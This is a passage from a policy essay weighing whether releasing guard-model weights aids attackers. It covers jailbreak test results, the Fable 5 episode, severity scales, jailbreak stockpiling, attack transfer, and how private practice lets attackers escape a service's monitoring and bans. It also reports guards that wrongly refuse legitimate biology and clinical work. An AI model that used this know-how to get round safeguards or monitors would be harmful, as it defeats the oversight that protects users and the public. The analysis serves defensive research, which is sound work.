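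Grading errors probably don't explain why the Claude and GPT models did so well. FAR.AI's staff read 200 responses from slightly older versions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking the doubtful cases.

Timm and colleagues conclude that an attacker refused by one model can try others, which supports Trager more than one might expect from the table. Claude's safeguards therefore limit what the attacker achieves only if he needs help that Grok and other poorly defended models can't give.

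FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models appear, and all four companies have since released newer ones. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a separate tracker in December 2026 that covers some of them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. We would expect this if premise 1 is true, although "weaken" could mean anything from a few more harmful answers to a complete failure.

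### How much expert work it takes

Anthropic's results show how much a safeguard can improve between versions. The first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of the company's test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. One participant in a public competition with cash rewards still found a universal jailbreak.

The 4.4% figure is the success rate per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within 16 attempts and almost a 90% chance within 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that catches one version of a prompt will usually catch similar ones. But the patient attackers Trager's argument is about could still have a high chance of eventually succeeding, even with a low success rate per attempt.

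Hours of work are a better measure. In 1,700 hours of testing on the next generation, people made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, which was not a universal jailbreak. Those hours are most of a year's full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, they would cost $170,000, about 3,000 times FAR.AI's figure for Grok. A government could easily afford this, but a lone attacker probably couldn't unless he were much better or luckier than Anthropic's testers.

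These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, so outside measurements carry more weight. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of harmful request. The UK government describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time the Institute's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak. That is a big improvement for the defence, but experts could still jailbreak the better-protected model in several hours. *State of Jailbreaks* reports a similar spread between companies, with about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and five hours for others.

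In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This is the most serious evidence against reading the zeros in FAR.AI's tests as proof of safety. Timm and colleagues list it among the methods they did not test, so their results don't show whether it works on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which came out after the announcement. An automated method could also replace months of expert work with spending on computing, at least for people who can build or obtain it.

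Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find jailbreaks and that companies can usually fix one once they learn of it. Premise 1, that determined attackers succeed "anyway", is therefore a claim that attackers find jailbreaks faster than developers fix them. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has changed his mind about whether attackers can stay ahead. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he has spent a decade studying how to make AI systems withstand attack, and until recently he was fairly pessimistic about stopping people who want to use AI to do as much harm as possible.

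Attackers who get past a safeguard might still fail, because a jailbroken model sometimes gives worse answers. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on a test of doctoral-level science from 74% to as little as 32%. Errors like these might stop an attacker who needs correct chemistry. But other jailbreaks did less damage, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable, so defenders can't rely on this loss for long.

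### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, two claims that someone had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led to a public argument over what a jailbreak is, and one of the claims led the American government to act. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted cyber defence partners. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in a sensitive area, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

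Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots with material on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had got around the model's own refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers in place. The article quotes no outside expert who had checked the outputs, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

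The second claim came from researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the American government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the launch. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, which Tom's Hardware notes included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic's first response, which referred to a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

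Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It says that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but produces more false positives in ordinary programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

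Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had its newest products at stake. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the government body that could confirm or contradict its account. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong", but the quoted words are Anthropic's description of CAISI's view. FAR.AI's tests, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, found no universal jailbreak, which gives Anthropic's account some independent support.

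Amazon's researchers are skilled and have a large company behind them, so they are a fair stand-in for determined attackers. They quickly found a jailbreak. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave them nothing they couldn't have got from an older model, we can't infer much from their success about whether an attacker could get dangerous help. The government's first reaction suggests that officials feared otherwise. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether the safeguard's failure mattered, even if they both accepted that it had failed.

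### Degrees of determination

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes.

*Capability gain* is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what he can already do with other tools, including weaker AI models. *Breadth* is how many different tasks or targets the same technique works on. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the top score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work,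 or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets zero.

Although the scale rates jailbreaks rather than people, it shows why "determined" is too simple a word for attackers. Anthropic separates knowledge of hacking, which it counts under capability gain, from skill with language models, which it counts under ease of weaponization. A professional hacker may never have written a jailbreak, while a teenager who jailbreaks chatbots for fun may not know what to do with the code he gets. A jailbreak that is easy to use but yields only material that only an expert can use would help the hacker much more than the teenager. Attackers also need time or contacts to get hold of a technique, which the scale counts under discoverability.

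So the claim that "determined attackers succeed anyway" should specify a combination of these things. Someone with FAR.AI's software and $300 can probably get a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro in at least one domain, but probably not for Fable 5. With a team of experts and a year, they might get one for Fable 5, and its usefulness would depend on what Fable 5 can do that Gemini can't. An attacker's chances can also improve if somebody else publishes the technique.

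Capability gain matters most. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, no other tool could find it, so a jailbreak that let a model discover it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would get a zero.

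This rule is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic. By the company's own account, Amazon's technique revealed nothing that other models couldn't find, so it would probably score zero, and the government would have had little reason to act. The draft limits this leniency by allowing raters to raise a jailbreak's calculated level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but never to lower it.

The companies have since moved towards a common standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft with four very similar components, each scored from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, capability gain again sets both an upper and a lower limit on the result, and the top score means that a jailbroken model can attack about as well as one without safeguards.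 The Forum asked for comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime. The companies behind the draft would have their own models graded by it, so the conflict of interest remains, though rivals have some reason to stop each other from bending the rules.

### Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves

All this evidence comes from attacks that someone has revealed. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on a blog about AI security, argues that skilled attackers may be saving their best methods for more capable models. Using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to notice and fix it, so an attacker who expects much better models next year may prefer to wait.

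The essay has a small mathematical model of this choice. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has an even chance of still working. Let *τ* be the number of months in which AI capabilities double, and assume that each doubling adds as much value to the jailbreak as it has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using it now, is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

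The first factor shrinks as the jailbreak becomes less likely to work, and the second grows as the models improve. The value is highest at

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or at zero if that number is negative. The essay takes *τ* to be about 4.3 months, from measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker does best to wait about 13 months. By then it has only a 47% chance of working but would be worth four times as much, so its expected value has nearly doubled. If the half-life is three months or less, he should use it at once.

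The half-life is therefore crucial, but nobody knows what it is. The essay mentions an estimate of about five years for secret flaws in ordinary software. AI safeguards change much faster. Anthropic, for example, retrained a classifier within three weeks of the Amazon report. But Anthropic knew about that technique, whereas a secret one lasts until somebody else finds it or an update happens to break it.

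If the essay is right, the risk is greater than the failure of public tests to break Fable 5 suggests. Premise 1 also becomes more plausible, because a group that already has a working jailbreak doesn't need the weights of a published guard model. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence that any group is. Such groups would also be few, because an attacker who wants to act next week has no reason to save a jailbreak for a year, and most people who would like a jailbreak don't have one to save.

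The objection can also make premise 1 impossible to disprove, if every successful attack counts as evidence that determined attackers succeed and every failure is taken to show only that the best attackers are waiting. The essay avoids this by predicting that stronger attacks will appear as models become more capable. The release of Fable 5 should have tempted some attackers to use attacks they had been holding back. Anthropic reviewed recent usage within days of the launch and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous help, but that was a short time, and an attacker who expected a still better model by Christmas would have kept waiting.

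## What attackers gain from having the safeguard's weights

Premise 2 is that publication adds little to what determined attackers achieve. Whether this is true depends on what an attacker can do with a copy of the guard model that he couldn't do with an ordinary account on the live service.

### What each level of access reveals

A guard model in effect draws a boundary between the content it allows and the content it blocks. Suppose the video game forum blocks every post that scores above 0.5, and two posts about cheating score 0.97 and 0.52. Someone who sees only that the forum blocked both posts knows which side of the boundary they are on, but not that the second almost got through.

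A person who can see the scores knows how far each post is from the boundary. Someone who holds the weights can score any text and examine how the model arrived at the score, including which parts of the text mattered most. With a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, he can also supply any policy and read the model's written reasoning under it.

The first level gives an attacker very little information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute's paper introducing an automated attack, explains that a strong guard blocks nearly every attempt, so the attacker can't tell whether a change has brought the attack closer to succeeding. Most earlier automated attacks fail under these conditions because they rely on scores or on the model's internal workings.

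The institute's own method succeeded using only information about whether each query was blocked. Against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, it raised the average score on a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with further prompting, using about 660,000 queries that cost $330. Against the classifier that checks inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5, it reached 75.6% with about 800,000 queries at a cost of $210.

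These results support Trager, since the attacker needed neither the weights nor much money, but he did need skill. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Published weights supply the information that older, better-known attacks rely on, at least for the published model. The weights may therefore matter less to the best attackers than to people who can run existing tools but couldn't have invented this method.

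A service can also reveal which of its layers refused a request, which is more information than a bare refusal but less than a score. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a test system with guard models on both input and output. They got past it for 71% of extremely harmful requests when they could see only which component had blocked each attempt. The rate was 33% when they instead developed the attack on a stand-in system whose weights they held, without ever querying the target.

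The 71% and 33% results show that an attacker can succeed without the safeguard's weights if he can keep trying, and that he has some chance on his first try if he has practised on a similar system. The gap between them doesn't measure how much having the weights helps, because the weights in the second test belonged to a different system.

Keeping the weights secret also doesn't fully hide the boundary between what a guard blocks and what it allows. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes copies of closed guards that researchers trained purely from the services' visible behaviour. They tested a copy of ChatGPT's guard on a different type of attack from the one used in training. Given one prompt that the real guard blocked and one that it allowed, the copy ranked them correctly 96% of the time, and 88% when the two attack types were swapped. But a copy that predicts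 most verdicts may not share the real guard's rare mistakes, which are what an attacker is looking for. Anyone building such a copy also has to send the service a lot of prompts first.

### Practice that nobody sees

The argument that determined attackers succeed anyway doesn't account for how many times they have to fail in view of the defender first. A closed service can log every attempt, look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts, but someone who practises on published weights at home leaves no trace until he turns to the live service.

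Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt on a live service has a 1% chance of being flagged, and that attempts are independent of one another. The chance that *n* attempts all escape notice is

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ

An attacker who needs 500 attempts and makes all of them on the live service escapes notice about 0.7% of the time. If he does most of the work in private and makes only 20 live attempts, he escapes notice about 82% of the time. His success rate could be the same in both cases, so a study that recorded only success rates would show no benefit from having the weights.

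The value of private practice depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose the monitoring has a blind spot, so that it flags 2% of attempts by half of the attackers and none by the other half. The average is still 1%, but an attacker now has about a 50% chance of going unnoticed over 500 attempts and about an 83% chance over 20. Private practice helps much less because half of the attackers were never at risk of being noticed. The assumption can also fail in a way that makes private practice more valuable. UK AISI recommends monitoring that looks for patterns across many interactions, and such a system should be far more likely to flag 500 similar attempts than 500 unrelated ones.

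In the institute's experiment, the developers had exempted its test accounts from enforcement measures such as bans. The institute says the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. Even if each query had only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the attacker, someone making 660,000 queries would escape notice only about half the time. The $330 is therefore a poor guide to what the attack would cost a criminal, whose main difficulty would be staying on the service long enough to finish.

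Defenders can also learn from failed attacks on a live service. The AI Security Institute, describing open models in general, says that releasing weights means giving up options that developers of closed models keep, including detecting misuse and improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge. A company that runs a published guard on its own server can still log and ban its users, but it can't see attackers practicing on copies elsewhere, so it gets fewer warnings before an attack succeeds.

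But some companies don't check their logs. If the homework company never does, a pupil can practise on its live service about as safely as at home, and he gains little from the published weights beyond convenience. Companies that monitor their users well therefore lose the most from publication.

### Why attacks carry over from one model to another

Practicing on a private copy of the safeguard helps attackers only if an attack that works on the copy also works on the live system. When the two run different models, the attack must transfer from one model to the other. Nolan mentions speculation among researchers that all large language models may encode language in ways that leave them open to the same attacks.

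Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a more precise version of this idea. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, its internal *representation*, and texts that the model treats as similar get similar lists. The researchers took 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and gave them 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they recorded which 100 others each model placed closest to it. The similarity of two models is then

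(neighbours that both models list) / (neighbours that at least one model lists)

counted over all the prompts. If two models each list 100 neighbours for a prompt and 50 of them are the same, the result for that prompt is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The researchers then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. When two models had very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so low similarity doesn't guarantee safety. The researchers also deliberately made some models more similar, in one case raising the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42, and more jailbreaks transferred afterwards. This suggests that similarity helps cause transfer rather than merely correlating with it.

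Angell and colleagues tested chat models, and they recommend separate classifiers as a remedy for the weakness they found. But many guard models are retrained chat models. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard come from the same three families the researchers tested, so the researchers' explanation probably applies to guards too, although they didn't check.

Results for defended systems fit this account. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) studies chat models trained to resist prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the material a model reads. Attacks developed on a model closely related to the target worked 63.9% of the time, and a little further work with the target's own weights raised this to 78.3%. Attacks developed on models from other families worked 0% of the time.

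Having the weights also helped attackers in the one comparison that involves published guard models, although those attacks aimed to make guards block harmless content. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), attacks on guards for images and text succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time when the attacker had the weights of the target guard. The same attacks succeeded only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time against a different guard. The researchers attribute the drop to the different components that the guards use to process images. Text-only guards may have more in common, so these figures probably understate how often attacks transfer between them.

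Attacks don't always transfer well between similarly built systems. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested image systems designed to withstand attack and found that attacks transferred better only between defences that were sensitive to the same changes in the input.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models in general may help malicious people find weaknesses in "similar closed models". It adds that these weaknesses are harder to find by working on the closed models alone, because their providers control and monitor access. The word "similar" is important because transfer falls off quickly between unrelated models.

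### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have measured how releasing a guard model's weights affects attacks on real services. Researchers could recruit attackers of varying skill, give the weights to a random half of them, and compare how many live attempts each group needed and how many accounts it lost. The service would have to apply its normal monitoring and bans.

The closest evidence is a laboratory test in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran eight existing attack methods against Azure Prompt Shield, a closed Microsoft guard that outputs only whether it has detected an attack. They ran the attacks first without help and then with scores from an open guard made by another company, Protect AI.

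| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Average success without the open guard | Average success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 78 | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| Prompt injections | 476 | 63.8% | 70.0% |

Attackers gain about one extra prompt out of 78 on jailbreaks, which could easily be chance. On prompt injections they gain about 29 out of 476, and seven of the eight methods improved, so this effect is probably real but small. Microsoft's guard had already missed 41% of the prompt injections before anyone altered them, which left less room for improvement.

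These figures seem to support premise 2 quite well. But Protect AI's model isn't a copy of Microsoft's, so the test applies mainly to closed services unrelated to the open guard. Hackett and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could query Microsoft's guard without limit, and they didn't report whether the open guard reduced the number of queries needed. The test therefore doesn't measure the benefit of practising unseen. Some of the researchers work for Mindgard, an AI security company with a commercial interest in showing that guards are weak. A larger effect would have suited the company better, so the small effect they reported is a little more convincing.

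### How much publication adds for each target

Publication plausibly helps attackers most against outside systems that run the published guard, because they can practise on the exact model that will check them. A company that had no guard before is still no worse off. For a company that replaced a closed moderation service with the published guard, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* gives figures that offer some idea of the possible harm. Before the switch, attackers had to practise on some other guard, which may have helped them very little. Now they can practise on the one the company uses. If the company monitors its users, Premise 2 is probably false for it, and Trager's argument then depends on the company gaining more from the switch than it loses.

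ChatGPT is harder to judge. The published models are relatives of OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, and the 63.9% result shows that attacks can transfer well between related models. But that result came from small models with nearly the same base, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner are as closely related. OpenAI's test scores don't settle this, because two models with similar scores can make different mistakes.

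Mavroudis replied to this worry that OpenAI has other safeguards in place, though he offered no measurement. OpenAI's use of Safety Reasoner supports him, because the company hasn't published the small classifiers that select sensitive content for Safety Reasoner to review. Knowing Safety Reasoner's weak points helps an attacker only with content that reaches it. The attacker also has to get past the main model's refusals, though UK AISI found jailbreaks of this kind much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. The final attempts still take place on a service that can log them and ban the attacker.

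The added risk to ChatGPT therefore seems moderate. It would be larger if OpenAI's safeguard layers tended to fail on the same prompts, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

Publishing a safeguard's weights probably gives attackers little help against an unrelated service such as Claude. Attack transfer between model families was 0% in one study and below 4% in another. Hackett and colleagues found only a small gain, even against a guard that performed far worse than Anthropic's.

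The 33% transfer result in STACK is the main reason for caution. If a live service were as weak as that test system and each request had a 1% chance of being flagged, an attacker who made 20 requests could expect answers to six or seven of them and would have an 82% chance of going unnoticed. Anthropic's safeguards have held up much better than the test system did, so the transfer rate against Claude is probably far lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, even if each one looks acceptable. Ten published guards, each slightly more like Anthropic's than the last, might together help an attacker more than any one of them.

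### When many companies run the same guard

Suppose 100 companies each run a guard that misses 5% of harmful prompts. If the guards are different and make unrelated mistakes, a prompt that gets past one of them will get past about five of the other 99. If all the companies run the same model with the same policy and threshold, it will get past all 99. Each company would measure the same 5% miss rate in its own tests either way.

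Computer scientists call this kind of dependence on one model *algorithmic monoculture*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the idea to software security, where several checks protect a product only if they are unlikely to fail in the same place. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so choosing a different published guard may help less in future than now. A company that runs gpt-oss as its main model and gpt-oss-safeguard as its guard has a related problem, because both may misread the same prompt.

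Companies can make their own copy less predictable. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the most obvious way is to keep the policy private, so that an attacker has to guess the policy text when he practises. This protection is weaker if the company has copied a public template or if its rules resemble everyone else's. Nolan also describes attacks that trick a classifier into disregarding its policy altogether, and keeping the wording secret would do little against those.

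A private threshold helps against prompts that score just below the threshold the attacker expects. A prompt that scores 0.45 on the attacker's copy passes at the usual threshold of 0.5 but fails at a company that has chosen 0.3, while a prompt that scores 0.05 passes at both. The lower threshold also produces more false positives.

Retraining the guard on the company's own examples changes the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows. But the retrained guard is still closely related to the published one, and attacks can transfer well between related models, so retraining probably removes only part of the weakness they share.

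Adding a second, unrelated check can do more. If the published guard misses 5% of harmful prompts and the second check misses 20%, only 1% get past both, provided that their mistakes are independent. If the second check shares the first one's weaknesses, the combined figure could stay close to 5%. The second check could be another AI model, a limit on how many requests a new account can make, or a person who reviews suspicious conversations. Such measures take money and staff time, however, and the small firms that Mavroudis expected to benefit most from a free guard often have the least to spare.

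## What published safeguards stop when others adopt them

A small firm that can't afford other checks may have no safeguards except a free guard model and the main model's own refusals. According to premise 3, the guard model lets such a firm stop less determined misusers, but that depends first on how well it works on ordinary requests.

### Two kinds of mistake

A guard's *catch rate* is the share of harmful requests it blocks, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Both are needed to judge a guard, because it could get a perfect catch rate by blocking everything or avoid false positives by blocking nothing.

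Suppose the homework company receives 10,000 messages a week and 100 of them are harmful.

| Guard | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Guard A | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 |
| Guard B | 95% | 10% | 95 | 990 |
| Blocks everything | 100% | 100% | 100 | 9,900 |

Guard B has the better catch rate, but it stops only five more harmful messages than guard A while blocking 891 more harmless ones. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, since the guard that blocks nothing handles 99% of the messages correctly.

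Researchers often combine the two kinds of mistake in one number, the F1 score. With R for the catch rate and P for the share of blocked messages that really were harmful, it is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Guard A scores 0.62 and guard B scores 0.16. The score depends on how common harmful messages are, so a guard can score well on a test set that is half harmful and much worse on real traffic.

Harmful content can be nearly as rare in practice as in this example. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) read 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged that 2.7% broke its rules. Mistral's Shieldstral, given Bluesky's policy, caught 96% of those posts. But it flagged 34% of all posts, and only 7% of the flagged posts had broken a rule. Bluesky's own moderation system caught only 12% of the violations but flagged nothing by mistake.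 A platform with a large review team might prefer Shieldstral, but a three-person company couldn't check a third of its traffic by hand.

### What OpenAI's own figures mean

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report released with the models, gives their accuracy on the company's main internal test. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI's private Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and GPT-5-thinking, a far bigger general model, scored 43.2%.

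The test behind the 46.3% score is unusually strict. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got the verdict right under every one. If there were five policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time. With ten policies, it would need to be right about 93% of the time on each to score about the same. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, and the score counts both missed violations and false positives as errors, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of violations the model catches.

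It is still useful for comparing models. The guard OpenAI kept for itself scored six to nine points higher, a small enough gap that outside developers got most of what the company had. The unmodified gpt-oss models scored about 32%, so the extra training helped a good deal, at least on policies and examples that OpenAI chose.

The report gives two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on many examples are more accurate, and the model is slow and expensive enough that a platform can't easily run it on everything. OpenAI partly gets around the second limit by running Safety Reasoner in the background, so that users don't have to wait and the company can still step in afterwards. OpenAI also has small classifiers that screen content first, and an outside company that wants these must find or train its own.

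### Requests the main model would have answered

Blocking a request does no good if the main model would have refused it anyway, yet most tests of guard models give the same credit for every harmful request blocked. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) directly measured the difference between these redundant blocks and useful ones, making the study the best available test of premise 3.

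He took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and had each one written in three ways, from blunt to indirect, with the same aim. He sent each version eight times to Gemma 4, an open-weight chat model from Google. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. Automated graders and human readers judged most of the answers to be harmful.

Four published guards also screened the requests, each with its threshold set to block 1% of harmless messages. The last column of the table below, calculated from Karne's other figures, gives the share of indirect requests that would still get an answer with the guard in place.

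| Guard | Blunt requests caught | Indirect requests caught, where Gemma refused anyway | Indirect requests caught, where Gemma would answer | Indirect requests still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% | 39% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 76% | 63% | 55% | 24% |

Llama Guard 3 looks excellent on blunt requests but is almost useless on the indirect requests that Gemma would answer. Karne traced the problem to guards and chat models both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. As a result, they tend to miss the same requests.

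gpt-oss-safeguard does much better, and its result is good evidence for premise 3. It cuts the share of indirect requests that get an answer by more than half. These requests also matter for less determined misusers in particular, because a teenager doesn't have to be evading anything to ask a question vaguely. He may just be embarrassed.

A guard helps much less against people who ask plainly. Gemma answered only 60 of the test sets' 647 requests in their original wording, so a guard could have lowered the success rate by at most about nine percentage points. Karne got similar results with a second chat model, Qwen3-32B. But both models are recent and have safety training, and small firms sometimes run older or weaker ones. A company whose main model refuses less reliably than Gemma would gain more from a guard.

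Guards can do very well in a narrow field. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous medical questions, tested small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of legitimate clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. That difference could decide which guard is usable in a hospital where nurses regularly ask about overdose limits.

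### What a company would have used instead

A company that would otherwise have run no guard gets the full benefit shown in Karne's table. If a company switches from WildGuard to gpt-oss-safeguard, the share of indirect requests that still get an answer falls only from 28% to 24%.

Other comparisons also suggest that newer guards are not reliably better than older ones. In *RealGuard* (2026), the makers of a rival guard report that Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of harmful requests across public test sets, about the same as Llama Guard 3, while WildGuard, from 2024, caught 90%. On the harder task of judging replies, the figures were 53% for Llama Guard 4, 54% for Llama Guard 3 and 72% for WildGuard. Lenin and colleagues, who also make a guard, give the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard an average F1 score of 80.9% on replies, just below WildGuard's 81.4% and well above the largest ShieldGemma's 65.6%.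 Both teams have a reason to make their own guards look good, but not to favour WildGuard over Llama Guard.

A company could also prompt a general-purpose model to act as a guard instead of using a specialised one. McKenzie and colleagues tried this before they developed the staged attack in STACK. They protected a chat model with various published guards on input and output, then ran three existing attacks that don't adapt to the guard. To compare the guards fairly, they set each one to refuse 15% of harmless requests. That is far more than most companies would tolerate, and it should have made the guards look strong.

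Many of the guards still did very poorly, and most did worse on the extremely harmful requests than on the general set. ShieldGemma was the best of the published guards against the most effective attack, but Google's ordinary Gemma 2 model, given instructions and a few examples, beat it on every attack. On the extremely harmful requests, the most effective attack never got past the prompted Gemma 2. Google built ShieldGemma from the same model, so here the special training seems to have produced a worse guard than a good prompt did.

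Majumdar and colleagues found the same on Bluesky. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 on random posts under its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, whereas Llama 4, the general model it derives from, scored 0.44. Shieldstral scored 0.13 and the corresponding Mistral model 0.35. Neither guard was made mainly for social media. The exact scores are uncertain because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules.

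In OpenAI's test, by contrast, special training raised accuracy from about 32% to 46%. The most likely explanation is that special training helps with content and policies like those it covered and may hurt elsewhere. A developer with unusual needs should therefore try a prompted general model before assuming a published guard is better. Such a developer would lose little if nobody published guards, provided good general models remained available. Attackers would also lose little if the general model's weights were public, because they could practise on it.

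### Threats hidden in biology data

The most discouraging results for published guards come from a test that LatchBio, a San Francisco company that makes software for biologists, ran in August 2026. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* covers six guards and 73 tasks, of which 33 concealed a biological threat and 40 were legitimate research.

| Guard | Threats caught | Legitimate tasks refused |
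|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% (8 of 33) | 28% (11 of 40) |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 9% | 12% |

gpt-oss-safeguard refused legitimate work slightly more often than it caught threats, so on these tasks its verdicts carried almost no information. Llama Guard 4 did better, but often for the wrong reasons. Its category for weapons of mass destruction came up 34 times on legitimate research and three times on real threats, and it flagged most of the threats it caught as abuse of a code interpreter. The guards seemed to react to the names of diseases. Five of the six refused a routine toolkit for editing the *Salmonella* genome.

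There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. LatchBio concedes that the tasks lie outside what some of these guards were trained to do, and only Llama Guard 4's list of categories includes biological weapons. The company also has a stake in the subject, since its customers suffer when safeguards refuse legitimate biology. Its overall score for Nemotron, about 28%, is also inconsistent with its other figures, because a guard that accepted 88% of the legitimate tasks and caught 9% of the threats would have been right about half the time.

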